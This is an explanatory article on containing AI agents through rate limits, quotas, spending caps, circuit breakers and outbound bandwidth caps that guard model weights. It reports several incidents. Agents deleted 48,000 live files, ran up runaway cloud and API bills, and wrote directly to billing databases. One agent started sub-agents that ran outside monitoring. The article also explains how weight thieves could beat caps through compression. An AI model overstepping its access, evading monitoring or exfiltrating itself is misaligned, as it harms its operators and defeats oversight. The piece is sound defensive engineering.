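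In any period of length T, the agent can take at most B + rT actions, because it starts with at most B tokens and gains at most rT more. If the bucket holds 20 tokens and gains two a minute, an agent can send 20 emails at once and up to 20 + 2 × 30 = 80 in any half hour. A simpler rule of one email every 30 seconds would allow about 60 in half an hour, but it would slow down an agent that had been idle and suddenly had a dozen customers to answer.

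A rate limit can count some actions more heavily than others. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes networks that deduct one token per byte, so large packets use up more of the allowance. A company can similarly deduct tokens for each record an agent reads or each file it deletes.

Two buckets can also limit the same action. Aboul-Magd's *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging* gives the combined bound as the smaller of the two separate bounds. Suppose the shop adds a second bucket that holds 100 tokens and gains ten an hour. The agent can still send 80 emails in half an hour, but only 340 in a day, instead of the 2,900 the first bucket alone would allow.

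When the bucket is empty, the limiter can delay the action, refuse it, or allow it and flag it for later review. Delay works well for harmless bursts, such as a batch of lookups. Refusal is usually safer for risky actions, because a delayed action might still run after someone has stopped the agent.

### Choosing the numbers

The limit has to be loose enough for normal work and tight enough that the company can respond before the agent does too much damage. Suppose the shop's logs show that the agent never corrects more than eight addresses at once or 20 in an hour. A token bucket that holds 20 tokens, one per correction, and refills at 20 an hour would not block normal work.

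Next, the shop decides how many wrong addresses it can tolerate, say 100. If an employee checks the changes often enough to stop a faulty agent within four hours, the agent can make at most 20 + 20 × 4 = 100 changes, which is within that number. If the shop instead waits three days for customers to complain, the agent can make up to 1,460 changes under the same rate limit.

The two requirements can conflict. If a sale raises normal use to 60 corrections an hour, the refill rate has to rise too, and a faulty agent could then make 260 changes in four hours. To stay within the limit of 100 changes, the shop would have to stop the agent within 80 minutes. If nobody is on duty over a 63-hour weekend, the shop would have to cut the refill rate to about one an hour.

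### What each limit should cover

A limit on one kind of action, or on one conversation, leaves gaps that a wider limit has to cover. The shop could use all four of these:

| Scope | Example | What it misses when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | 20 address changes an hour | An agent that does moderate harm in several ways at once |
| Session | Ten customer records per conversation | An attacker who opens many conversations |
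| Agent | 100 records a day for each copy | Many copies that fail together |
| Fleet | 500 records a day for all copies | One faulty copy that uses up everyone's allowance |

Sub-agents must draw on their parent's allowance, just as copies of an agent must share one set of caps. If an agent limited to 80 emails in half an hour could start ten sub-agents, each with a full allowance of its own, they could send 800. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent may split up a slow job to finish it sooner. The parent can share its allowance with the sub-agents or give them part of it and keep only the rest. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that does something similar for the amount of text agents exchange with a model, giving each agent a ceiling from a shared pool.

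A shared limit also needs a single counter that handles simultaneous requests correctly, or two agents could both use the last token. An early version of HiveMind's limiter on simultaneous requests silently broke when it lowered the limit while requests were in progress.

### Quotas and caps on records

A token bucket keeps refilling, so an agent that works slowly enough can continue forever. A quota caps the total for a task or a day. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, allows 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes for each task. *EffGen* (2026), a system for running agents on small models, allows between three and 20 tool calls, depending on the type of task. These limits vary so widely that it makes little sense to copy another system's. *Bounded Autonomy* set some of its limits by running separate validation tasks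 and kept them fixed during the final tests, and a company could do the same with typical jobs.

Quotas like these mainly prevent endless loops. They are much too loose for consequential actions, since an agent allowed 400 tool calls could issue 400 refunds. The shop therefore needs a separate, smaller quota for each action that could do serious harm.

For data, the quota should count records rather than requests. If one search can return 1,000 customers, an agent limited to 50 requests a minute could read the shop's whole database of 200,000 records in four minutes. Even if the database returned at most five records per request, the agent could read them all in about 13 hours. A daily cap on the number of records would prevent this.

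### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live Windows project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account, in Russian, in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale.

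The developer had asked the agent to update a copy of the project. An existing script couldn't do this in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, it also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the file history was unrecoverable, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. The agent warned the developer only after the script had finished.

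The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, including 7,332 files from the old copy that it was supposed to delete. The table shows how many files the script could have deleted under two possible limits, assuming the developer needed ten minutes to notice the problem and stop it.

| Limit on deletions | After 103 seconds | After ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55,550 | 55,550 |
| 100 a second | 10,300 | 55,550 |
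| 20 at once, then two a minute | 23 | 40 |

A limit of 100 deletions a second would have slowed the script to less than a fifth of its speed, but it would still have finished in just over nine minutes, before the developer could react. The stricter limit would have saved nearly everything, but the legitimate part of the job would have taken about 61 hours, so the developer would probably have turned the limit off. A quota fits this task better. If the sandbox had stopped the script after 8,000 deletions, slightly more than the job needed, at least 40,000 live files would have survived.

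Either limit would have to count individual deletions in the file system. The agent did all the damage by running one script, so a limiter that counted tool calls would have registered a single action.

No rate limit helps when one action does all the damage, as a single call did at PocketOS.

### Delays, approvals and circuit breakers

A company needs time to intervene before actions like the PocketOS deletion take effect. With delayed execution, the system accepts the request, notifies someone and carries it out only after a waiting period, as Railway now does with deletions made through its API. A cleanup script can similarly move files to a holding folder, which a separate program empties a week later.

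Delaying an agent's action is useful only if someone reads the notification and can cancel the action, and the agent can't shorten the wait. The delay should be long enough to cover a weekend. The system should check the request again before carrying it out, since a server that was unused on Friday may be in use by Monday. Delay doesn't work for replies in a live chat, and it can't protect data that the agent has already read.

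Other actions can proceed immediately up to a threshold and need a person's approval above it. The threshold should be high enough to keep requests rare, because Claude Code's users readily approve frequent prompts. It should also apply to a running total, because an agent could otherwise delete 99 files at a time and never reach a threshold of 100. The approver needs to see what the action will do, not just the command. A developer asked to approve "delete the old copy" would probably have agreed, but a trial run listing 55,550 files would have looked wrong for a job that should have deleted about 7,300.

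Approvers can be slow to respond. *SPOQ* (2026), a system for coordinating coding agents, suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or setting a timeout, after which the agent skips the step, aborts or continues as best it can. Continuing may be fine for a question about code style, but an agent must not go ahead with a large deletion unless someone approves it.

A circuit breaker stops an agent after repeated errors. HiveMind's breaker tracks the last 20 requests to a model service and blocks all further requests if at least half failed. After ten seconds, it lets one test request through and resumes normal operation if that succeeds. This is a good way to protect an overloaded service, but a breaker meant to contain a faulty agent should keep blocking requests until a person has looked at what happened.

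Blocked agents often keep making tool calls for a long time. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that they used on average 54.4% of their remaining budget on further tool calls after gathering enough evidence about their situation. When the sandbox failed early, 79.3% of the later calls by one model, Kimi, repeated an earlier call, compared with 5.9% for Haiku. A circuit breaker that counts identical calls would therefore catch Kimi quickly but might miss Haiku, so it should also count refused requests and total failures.

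A circuit breaker that responds only to errors misses harmful actions that succeed. Neither the PocketOS deletion nor the 48,000-file deletion depended on a series of failed requests. For actions such as deletions, the breaker should also trip when an unusually high number succeed.

### Does throttling only delay an attacker?

One objection to rate limits is that an automated attacker can wait. At two records a minute, copying the shop's database would take about 69 days, but a program can run that long, and slow copying may look like normal work. If nobody notices, the attacker ends up with the same data.

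Delay still gives the company more chances to detect the attack and stop it. An engineer who reads the access log every four hours would check it more than 400 times in those 69 days. Delay also reduces how much a thief can take before access expires automatically. If the thief's token expires after 15 minutes, the limit of 20 records at once and two a minute allows at most 50 records before the thief needs a new token.

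How much throttling helps depends on what triggers detection. If a person checks the log at fixed times, halving the rate roughly halves the number of records lost before the next check. If an alarm goes off after 500 suspicious lookups, the attacker gets 500 records at any speed, and throttling reduces only what they take between the alarm and the shutdown. If the shutdown comes 20 minutes after the alarm, the attacker would take 1,000 more records at 50 a minute, or 40 more at two a minute.

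The objection is therefore right about systems that nobody monitors and attackers who need only one record or password. In other cases, throttling is worth having, as long as the company also sets a quota that attackers can't get around by waiting.

### What the agent should receive

An agent that reaches a limit should receive a message stating which limit it reached, whether the action ran, when it may try again and how to ask a person for help. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a guide to building the software around a model, says three different problems can produce the same error code. An overloaded service calls for a wait of seconds, a short rate limit calls for a wait of about a minute, and a used-up allowance means stopping until the provider's stated reset time. Joshi recommends never showing a reset time that the provider didn't state.

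HiveMind instead hides temporary errors from the agent. Its proxy waits and retries, so the request just seems slow. This is convenient when a service is briefly overloaded, but it doesn't suit a safety limit, because an agent that doesn't know it has hit the limit can't change its plan or report the problem.

A clear message can also encourage workarounds. In *EffGen*, a failing tool returns an error after three retries, and the agent may then try other tools. This is useful when a calculator breaks, but an agent that has reached its deletion limit in one tool might switch to a shell command. The limit therefore has to count all deletions, whichever tool the agent uses.

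### Faults to look for

Retry storms occur when rejected requests produce more requests. In Joshi's software, one part tries a failed request three times, and another part repeats that process up to six times, for a total of up to 18 attempts. Several agents can also retry at the same moment and hit the limit again. Companies can prevent this by making one component responsible for all retries and adding random delays.

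The evidence that central retries help comes mostly from simulation. Agyemang and colleagues tested 11 simulated agents that shared a mock model service. Seven failed when HiveMind's retries were off. With the full system, none failed in one run, but 18% failed in another run of the same scenario. In tests with real models on local servers, all ten agents finished with or without HiveMind, because those servers queue requests themselves.

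Limits can also interrupt a transaction halfway. If the shop's agent pays a refund but reaches its limit before marking the order as refunded, a later session may pay the customer again. The limiter should reserve enough allowance for both steps before the first starts, and each refund should carry a unique number so that the payment system ignores duplicates.

Time limits can mislead an agent about whether a command has stopped. Joshi found that a command with a three-second limit kept running after the software reported a timeout, and completed its work. An agent that trusted the report might have run the command again. The software should either kill the command or tell the agent that it is still running.

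Warnings give an agent a chance to finish or undo its current step. *SPOQ* recommends warning an agent at 80% of the limit, slowing it at 90% and stopping it at 100%. HiveMind warns at 85% and saves the agent's state before stopping it, so that someone can resume the work.

Finally, a limit may be so loose that it never takes effect. If an agent has never made more than 20 address changes in an hour, a limit of 1,000 gives the shop little protection, even though it looks reassuring on a list of controls. The shop should compare each limit with the highest normal use in its logs and with the loss it could afford. It should also check that the agent's actions count towards the limit whichever part of the code runs them. Joshi warns that an agent can run indefinitely if the code that resumes an interrupted task skips the step counter.

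## Capping spending and computing power

An agent that can spend money needs spending limits separate from any limit on how many actions it takes, because the cost of an action can vary widely. One model call may cost a fraction of a cent and the next several dollars, and a single command can rent a machine that costs money every hour until someone switches it off.

### What an agent can use up

Companies pay for most models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. (These tokens are unrelated to access tokens or the tokens in a token bucket.) The runtime sends the model all the text so far at every step, so each step of a long task tends to cost more than the last. An agent may also call paid tools, rent cloud machines, buy goods, and start sub-agents that can do the same.

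| What the agent uses | How the cost gets out of hand | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | A loop repeats a long request | Tokens per call; steps and money per task |
| Paid tools, such as a search service | The agent keeps retrying a failing call | Calls and money per day |
| Cloud machines | They keep charging after the agent has stopped | Number and size of machines; an automatic shut-off time |
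| Sub-agents | Each one uses all of the above | Number of sub-agents; one budget shared with the parent |
| Purchases | The agent buys the wrong thing, or buys it twice | Merchant, amount and expiry |

Limits on steps and time are the easiest to set because they don't depend on prices, but they only roughly limit cost. A spending limit caps cost directly, but it needs accurate prices and up-to-date usage data. For cloud machines, a company can often do without usage data by capping the number of machines and their hourly price. If an agent can have at most two machines at a time, at up to $0.50 an hour each, they can cost at most $24 a day.

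### Alerts and hard caps

Many companies have only a billing alert. Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, points out that if the alert arrives at midnight on a Saturday, spending may continue until someone reads the email on Monday, whereas a hard cap would stop it automatically.

Prepaid credit also works as a hard cap, provided automatic top-up is off. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, caught an agent wasting $1,000 on tokens, according to *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) reports that Jenkins had set the agent's account to charge another $1,000 to a card whenever the balance reached zero, so running out of credit never stopped the agent.

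### Reserving money before each call

A company can enforce its own cap at a gateway that handles all of the agent's paid calls. The gateway treats each call as follows:

1. It works out the most the call could cost and reserves that amount.
2. If the remaining balance is too small, it refuses the call.
3. When the call finishes, it deducts the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation.

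In other words, the gateway allows a call only if

money spent + money reserved + largest possible cost of this call ≤ cap

Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes. An agent requests a call that sends 20,000 tokens and caps the reply at 16,000. The call can cost at most $0.10 + $0.40 = $0.50, so the gateway reserves that amount. If the reply takes only 2,000 tokens, the call costs $0.15 and the gateway releases the remaining $0.35.

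Without reservations, calls that run at the same time can exceed the cap. Suppose an agent has spent $99.99 of a $100 budget and starts twenty calls at once, each costing up to $0.50. A gateway that checks only whether any money remains will allow all twenty, and the total could reach $109.99. With reservations, it would refuse all of them. As with rate limits, the check and the reservation have to happen as one operation.

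Reservations can make the gateway refuse work that the budget could have covered, because twenty calls tie up $10 even if they end up costing $3. Lowering the maximum reply length reduces this problem but cuts some answers short. If a call times out, the gateway should keep its reservation, since the provider may still charge for the call, and make a new reservation for any retry.

Some commercial gateways do part of this. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, sets up Microsoft's gateway for a support agent that makes nine model calls per ticket. The agent gets 4 million tokens a day, enough for about 208 tickets. The gateway estimates the size of each prompt before forwarding it, but not the size of the reply, so a long reply can still exceed the limit. Without the estimate, the gateway can detect that a call exceeded the limit only from the response,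 so it can block only later calls.

Bertram also describes two ways to get extra budget by accident. The gateway counts tokens separately in each region, so a company that adds a second region doubles the allowance. And if the gateway identifies each agent by a label the agent supplies, an agent with a new label gets a new budget. The gateway should take the identity from the agent's login credentials instead.

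A cap based on billing data has a further weakness, which is that the data arrives late. If an agent spends $50 an hour and the billing system is six hours behind, the agent can spend another $300 after reaching the cap. A rough bound on the total overrun is

overrun ≤ (parallel calls × largest cost per call) + (spending rate × delay)

A company that can't afford to spend more than $1,000 should therefore set this cap below $700, to leave room for the delay.

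### Two runaway bills

The first case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Churchill (2026) retells the case, which involved no attacker, in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in charges. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases.

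These calls cost about $3.33 each on average, and the agent made at least 250 a minute. A $100 task budget, enforced by reservation, would have stopped it after no more than about 30 calls, or roughly seven seconds. A billing alert would probably have arrived after the agent had spent all the money. But a budget would not have protected the databases during those seven seconds, so the agent also needed narrower permissions.

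In the second case, from May 2026, someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network for experimenting with internet routing. The network engineer Lan Tian documented the episode in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. DN42's members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have run the scan. The agent then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

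Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, adds that most of the bill came from the duplicates, which the agent created when it retried failed deployments. Cross seems to be wrong in naming Lan Tian as the operator who paid, though, because Lan Tian was writing about someone else.

A token budget would have done little here, because the company would have kept paying for the machines after the agent stopped. A spending cap might have failed too, since InfoQ reports that AWS's budget tools use cost data that lags by up to 24 hours. Limits on the machines would have worked much better. AWS customers can block large machine types for a whole account, and InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload its own account so that the block affects nothing else. The company should also limit the number of machines, since an agent could rent many small ones.

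Alerts can be faster if they respond to the action instead of its cost. AWS's activity log records a new machine within minutes of its creation, so an alert on that record could have reached the DN42 operator almost a day before the card charge did.

### What the providers' caps cover

Until 2026, customers of the large cloud providers mostly had to build their own hard spending caps. Google announced its caps on 28 July that year, in Nambi (2026), *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, and AWS followed on 16 September. OpenAI brought back hard limits on 22 July, according to Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*.

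The table compares four providers' monthly spending caps. The AWS and Google rows are based on the companies' own documentation, which for Google is *Manage spend cap budgets*. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows are based on Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), a partly AI-written post that summarizes those companies' documentation.

| Provider | Scope | Delay | What stops | What can still cost money |
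|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | One project; up to ten projects can have limits | No figure given | Everything in the project | Nothing beyond the limit, according to AWS |
| Google Cloud | One service in one project | Minutes for AI services | New requests to that service | Requests in progress, storage, running machines, fixed commitments |
| OpenAI | A project or the whole organization | No figure given | Model requests | Anything the agent buys elsewhere |
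| Anthropic | A workspace or the whole organization | No figure given | Model requests | Anything the agent buys elsewhere |

AWS's cap is the broadest, but only a limited number of customers can use it so far, and it is unclear how quickly the cap acts. AWS calls spend limits a type of AWS Budgets, a tool that InfoQ found could run up to a day late, so a company should test the delay before relying on the cap. The company should also set the limit before the agent starts work, because AWS won't accept a limit below its own estimate of the project's likely spending, and that estimate rises if an agent has already started many machines. The limit must also be at least $20.

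Google's cap covers only four services, including the Gemini API and a service for running containers. It doesn't cover ordinary virtual machines, so it would not have stopped an agent from renting machines as the DN42 agent did. The cap acts quickly on AI services because Google estimates the cost from list prices instead of waiting for the bill. But PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for caps on the Gemini API, and customers pay for anything they use in that time. At the accounting agent's rate, ten minutes would cost more than $8,300.

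Restarting a service can also remove the protection. If an employee lifts a Google cap by hand, it won't take effect again that month unless someone raises the amount. If nobody has fixed the agent, it then runs with no cap. Google also lifts every cap automatically at the start of the next month, so an agent stuck in a loop could start spending again.

The main danger with OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending controls is that a company may be wrong about which limit, if any, applies. OpenAI's spending alerts don't block anything, and the hard limit is a separate setting. Anthropic's default workspace can't have its own limit, so an agent that uses it can spend up to the limit for the whole organization. Guildwise HQ also warns that Anthropic returns one error code when a customer reaches the limit it set and another when it reaches the one Anthropic set. Software that recognizes only the second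 code may keep retrying calls that can't succeed.

A provider's cap works best as a backup to the company's own gateway, which can act before each call and set a budget for each task. The provider's cap limits spending that bypasses the gateway.

### Should hard caps be the default?

*We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026) argues that services that charge by usage should cut customers off at a set amount unless the customer chooses otherwise. Coding agents have made it easy to create software that costs money to run, and the people creating it have often never managed a cloud account. Willison proposes a prominent checkbox for removing the cap, with a plain statement that the customer must then pay whatever the service charges.

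The main objection is that a cap can take a working service offline. Willison expects most businesses would still prefer errors to an unexpected bill of $10,000 or more. That is probably true of a prototype, but a shop that takes $20,000 an hour in sales would lose more from an hour's outage than from a $10,000 bill. AWS recommends its limits for experiments and test environments, and for live services only if a brief pause is acceptable.

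Heaton describes a cap as a choice between two failures, stopping the service or letting the bill grow. Test environments and internal tools should stop at the cap, but a live shop on its busiest day probably should keep running, with an alert that reaches someone who can act.

Willison has the better argument about the default, because a default matters most to people who haven't thought about spending caps. A company with a busy online shop usually has staff who can opt out, whereas someone trying out an agent at home may not know that the bill has no upper limit. But providers shouldn't impose caps on existing live services without warning. A forgotten cap can also do lasting damage, since AWS permanently deletes a paused project's data if the customer does nothing for 90 days.

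### Shutting down in stages

A cap is less disruptive if the company cuts less important work first. AWS offers three optional steps before the limit. About seven days before AWS expects a project to reach the limit, it stops new resources from starting. Two days later it pauses idle resources, and a day after that it pauses the most expensive active ones. These steps work well when costs rise slowly, but an agent that spends a month's budget in an hour would probably reach the limit before any of them helped.

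"Pausing" can also be destructive. When AWS pauses an expensive virtual machine under the third step, it saves copies of the disks and then terminates the machine. When it pauses reserved capacity for a customized model, it deletes the model's weights, so the customer has to train the model again.

A company can limit its own services in gentler stages. Vercel's *Spend Management* describes how the web host can notify a customer's software when spending reaches a set amount. That software can then replace a website with a static version, which still shows pages but no longer runs costly code.

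The online shop could do something similar with a daily model budget of $200 for its support agent. At $140, the gateway would stop background work, such as summarizing old conversations. At $180, the agent would finish its open conversations, and new ones would go to employees. If each call can cost up to $0.50, the last $20 covers at least 40 calls. An ordinary program should then switch off any machines the agent has rented, because the agent can't do this once its budget is spent.

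Guildwise HQ suggests requiring the owner's approval before starting any task with an estimated cost above a chosen threshold. The hard cap then matters only if the estimate was wrong or someone forgot the rule.

Critical work also needs a budget that other work can't use up. If the shop's support agent and an experimental marketing agent call Gemini from the same Google project, one cap covers both, and a loop in the marketing agent can shut down customer support. Giving each agent its own project and key prevents this and lets the shop see which agent spent the money.

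### Attackers who use up the budget

Some attackers deliberately run up a victim's costs, an attack security specialists call "denial of wallet". Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows* reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ranks unbounded consumption sixth on its 2026 list of the top ten risks for language models.

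A hard cap limits the bill, but it also lets an attacker shut the service down. If a conversation with the shop's agent can cost $2, an attacker could use up the $200 budget with 100 fake conversations. The shop can make this harder by limiting each customer to $2 a day and all visitors who have never placed an order to a combined $50. An attacker using new accounts could then use up only the $50, leaving $150 for existing customers. Some genuine new customers would have to wait for an employee, but that is much better than losing the whole service.

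Stolen keys lead to larger bills. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its machines and ran up $14,000 in a day on Claude models. The agency had built a chatbot that used a cheap model and expected a bill under $100, but its keys worked with every model AWS offered. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that some victims' fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day.

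If a thief uses a stolen key directly with the provider, the provider's cap can stop the spending but the company's own gateway can't. The loss depends on how quickly the cap acts. If the thief spends $14,000 a day, a cap that acts ten minutes late would let through about $100 more than the limit, while one that acts a day late would let through $14,000 more. A key that works only with the cheap model would reduce the loss further.

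### Agents that buy things

An agent that makes purchases should never have the number of an ordinary company card, which it could use for almost anything up to the credit limit. Many card issuers also offer virtual cards, which have separate numbers that the company can restrict and cancel. A shop that wants an agent to order cardboard boxes could set up a virtual card that works only at one packaging supplier, for at most $300 in total, until Friday evening.

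The merchant limit stops an injected instruction from making the agent pay an attacker's shop. It works poorly for large marketplaces, where one merchant name covers thousands of sellers and the agent could buy gift cards that are nearly as good as cash. These marketplaces need to approve the individual item or seller.

The spending limit should apply to the total as well as to each purchase, and it should include tax and delivery. With card payments, the issuer already reserves the money before the merchant collects it. But the final charge can be higher than the reserved amount, for example at a hotel, so a shop that pays by card should check how its issuer handles the difference.

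Once a spending permission expires, it can't be used for new charges, such as those that begin when a free trial turns into a subscription. A shop using the agent may still owe the money under the contract even if its card is declined, so the agent shouldn't be able to agree to recurring charges without approval.

A limit on the number of purchases helps prevent duplicate orders. AWS lets customers with a spend limit buy only one internet domain every 24 hours, and refuses the purchase if the price would exceed the spend limit. For the boxes, the shop could allow only one order and lock the delivery address so that a hijacked agent can't send them to someone else. The agent could still order the wrong size, but the shop would lose at most $300, or less if the supplier accepts returns.

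## Limiting outbound bandwidth to protect model weights

A company that hosts a model's weights can make them harder to steal by capping how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. The weights are so large that copying them out under the cap would take a long time.

Bandwidth caps are for AI laboratories, the cloud providers that run their models, and companies that have trained a model on private data and run it themselves. Most companies that use agents don't need caps. The online shop's agent calls a model through the provider's interface, so the shop doesn't hold the weights. A company that runs an openly published model unchanged doesn't need to protect the weights, since anyone can download them.

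Agents add to the risk when they work close to the weights, for example by writing training code or running experiments. An attacker who hijacks such an agent may gain a route to the weights, and a model pursuing the wrong goal might try to copy itself out. Monitoring may miss the attempt, but a cap on outbound data would still apply. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report by the security blog rud.is, describes an agent at Anthropic that was working on a cluster with very sensitive resources. It started sub-agents that ran outside the company's monitoring, and staff found out only because one sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs.

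### Size divided by rate

If S is the size of the weights and r is the permitted outbound rate, the shortest time in which anyone can copy the whole model over the network is

T = S / r

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a 1 TB model whose servers send customers about 1 TB of text a day. An uncapped connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry the weights out in about 13 minutes. The provider can't set the cap below what its customers need, so the lowest possible cap is 1 TB a day, or about 11.6 MB a second. A cap alone can therefore delay the loss of the weights by at most about a day.

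A thief who used the whole allowance would leave nothing for customers, and someone would soon notice. In practice, though, a cap needs headroom for busy periods. If the provider sets the cap at 1.5 TB a day, a thief could take the spare 0.5 TB each day and finish in two days without slowing anyone's replies.

The cap has to apply to the combined traffic of all the servers, just as copies of an agent have to share one set of limits. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. The provider's own large transfers need a separate, approved route, because sending a new model to another data centre looks much like stealing it. Without that route, the cap would have to be too high to be useful.

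As with other rate limits, the extra time helps only if someone is looking for the theft. Suppose staff have a 5% chance of noticing it each day. A one-day theft would succeed 95% of the time, a ten-day theft about 60% of the time, and a 200-day theft almost never. A model stolen that slowly may also be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

### From a 2024 proposal to Anthropic's controls

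Ryan Greenblatt worked out the idea in detail in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Greenblatt hoped that a developer could limit total uploads so tightly that even an attacker in full control of the servers could never extract the weights. This would work only if the model's lifetime output were not much larger than the model itself. Greenblatt argued that this condition might hold, at least for a developer's best model, because a developer that expected to generate far more text than the model had learned from would usually do better to spend more on training.

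Greenblatt also pointed out that much of the text a model handles never has to leave the servers that hold its weights. Prompts are inbound, and hidden reasoning and rejected drafts can stay on the servers. This helps with agents, because their runtime sends the model a long text at every step and often gets back only a short tool call.

Greenblatt, who disclaimed expertise in security, gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that upload limits would at least be a useful line of defence. The 25% estimate now looks optimistic for popular models. At 1 TB a day, a 1 TB model sends out about 180 times its own size in six months, so a cap can delay theft but can't rule it out.

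Anthropic introduced a version of these limits in May 2025, as part of stricter security for Claude Opus 4. Its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" were one of more than 100 security measures, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected. It also found that introducing the controls forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved detection in general.

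*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Greenblatt's proposal and Anthropic's controls as examples of the same approach. Citing them together doesn't show that Anthropic took the idea from Greenblatt, who assumed it was already well known.

Outsiders can't easily tell how tight Anthropic's limits have become. According to rud.is, the August 2026 risk report lists egress bandwidth limits among ten controls that protect the weights, but the public version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which. The report also says the protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with new, undisclosed ways to break in, and that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder as it adds computing sites with uneven security, and as its other defences make stealing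 the weights relatively more attractive.

### Compressing the text that customers receive

Compressing legitimate text lets the provider lower the cap without affecting customers. In Greenblatt's design, the strong model runs in an inner data centre, and a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, runs both there and in an outer one. The inner centre compresses each reply using the weaker model. The outer centre uses its copy to restore the text and sends it to the customer.

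The compression method is arithmetic coding, which gives likely text short codes and unlikely text long ones. A language model suits this because it estimates how likely each next token is. If the weaker model would almost certainly have produced the same token, that token takes up almost no space.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far this can go. The first two rows below come from earlier work they cite, and the others from their own tests on mathematics, science and coding problems. The last column assumes 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of customer text a day, with no headroom.

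| Method | Compressed size | What the customer receives | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a common compression program | 33% | The exact text | 3 days |
| Arithmetic coding with a language model, on Wikipedia | About 10% | The exact text | 10 days |
| Choosing the most compressible of ten answers | 6.3% | One of the ten answers | 16 days |
| Asking the model for a short rewrite | 3.4–3.9% | A terser answer | 26–29 days |
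| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | A smaller model's revised answer | 250 days to over four years |

Arithmetic coding was about twice as effective on chatbot conversations when combined with adapters, which are small files of extra weights that specialize a model for one subject. Nearly all of the gain remained when software chose the adapter from the prompt alone.

Exact compression is the safest choice for agents, because a tool call with one changed character may fail or do the wrong thing. Short rewrites suit chat better. In tests on mathematics and coding, choosing answers for their compressibility didn't make them less accurate.

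The last row is much less practical than it looks. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The stronger Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. Only the ten answers have to leave the inner centre, because a copy of Haiku there can predict the questions. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not, this method corrected 23–72% on the easier benchmarks and 7–38% on the harder ones.

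Most of the improvement seems to come from Haiku thinking again, not from Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did at least as well as with Opus's help on three of the eight benchmarks and nearly as well on most of the others. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 19% by itself and 23% with Opus's help.

Replies that the method can't handle need a fallback, and the fallback then determines the cap. If ten bits were enough for 30% of the text and the rest compressed to 10% of its size, the total would still be about 7% of the original size. Copying the weights would take 14 days, compared with ten if all the text were compressed to 10%.

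Thieves can compress too. From tests on models much smaller than the leading ones, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, conclude that a thief could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. If c is the fraction of the original size that remains, the bound becomes

T = (S × c) / r

| Outbound cap | Uncompressed weights | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
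|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB a day | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| 100 GB a day (text at 10%) | 10 days | 15 hours | 2.4 hours |
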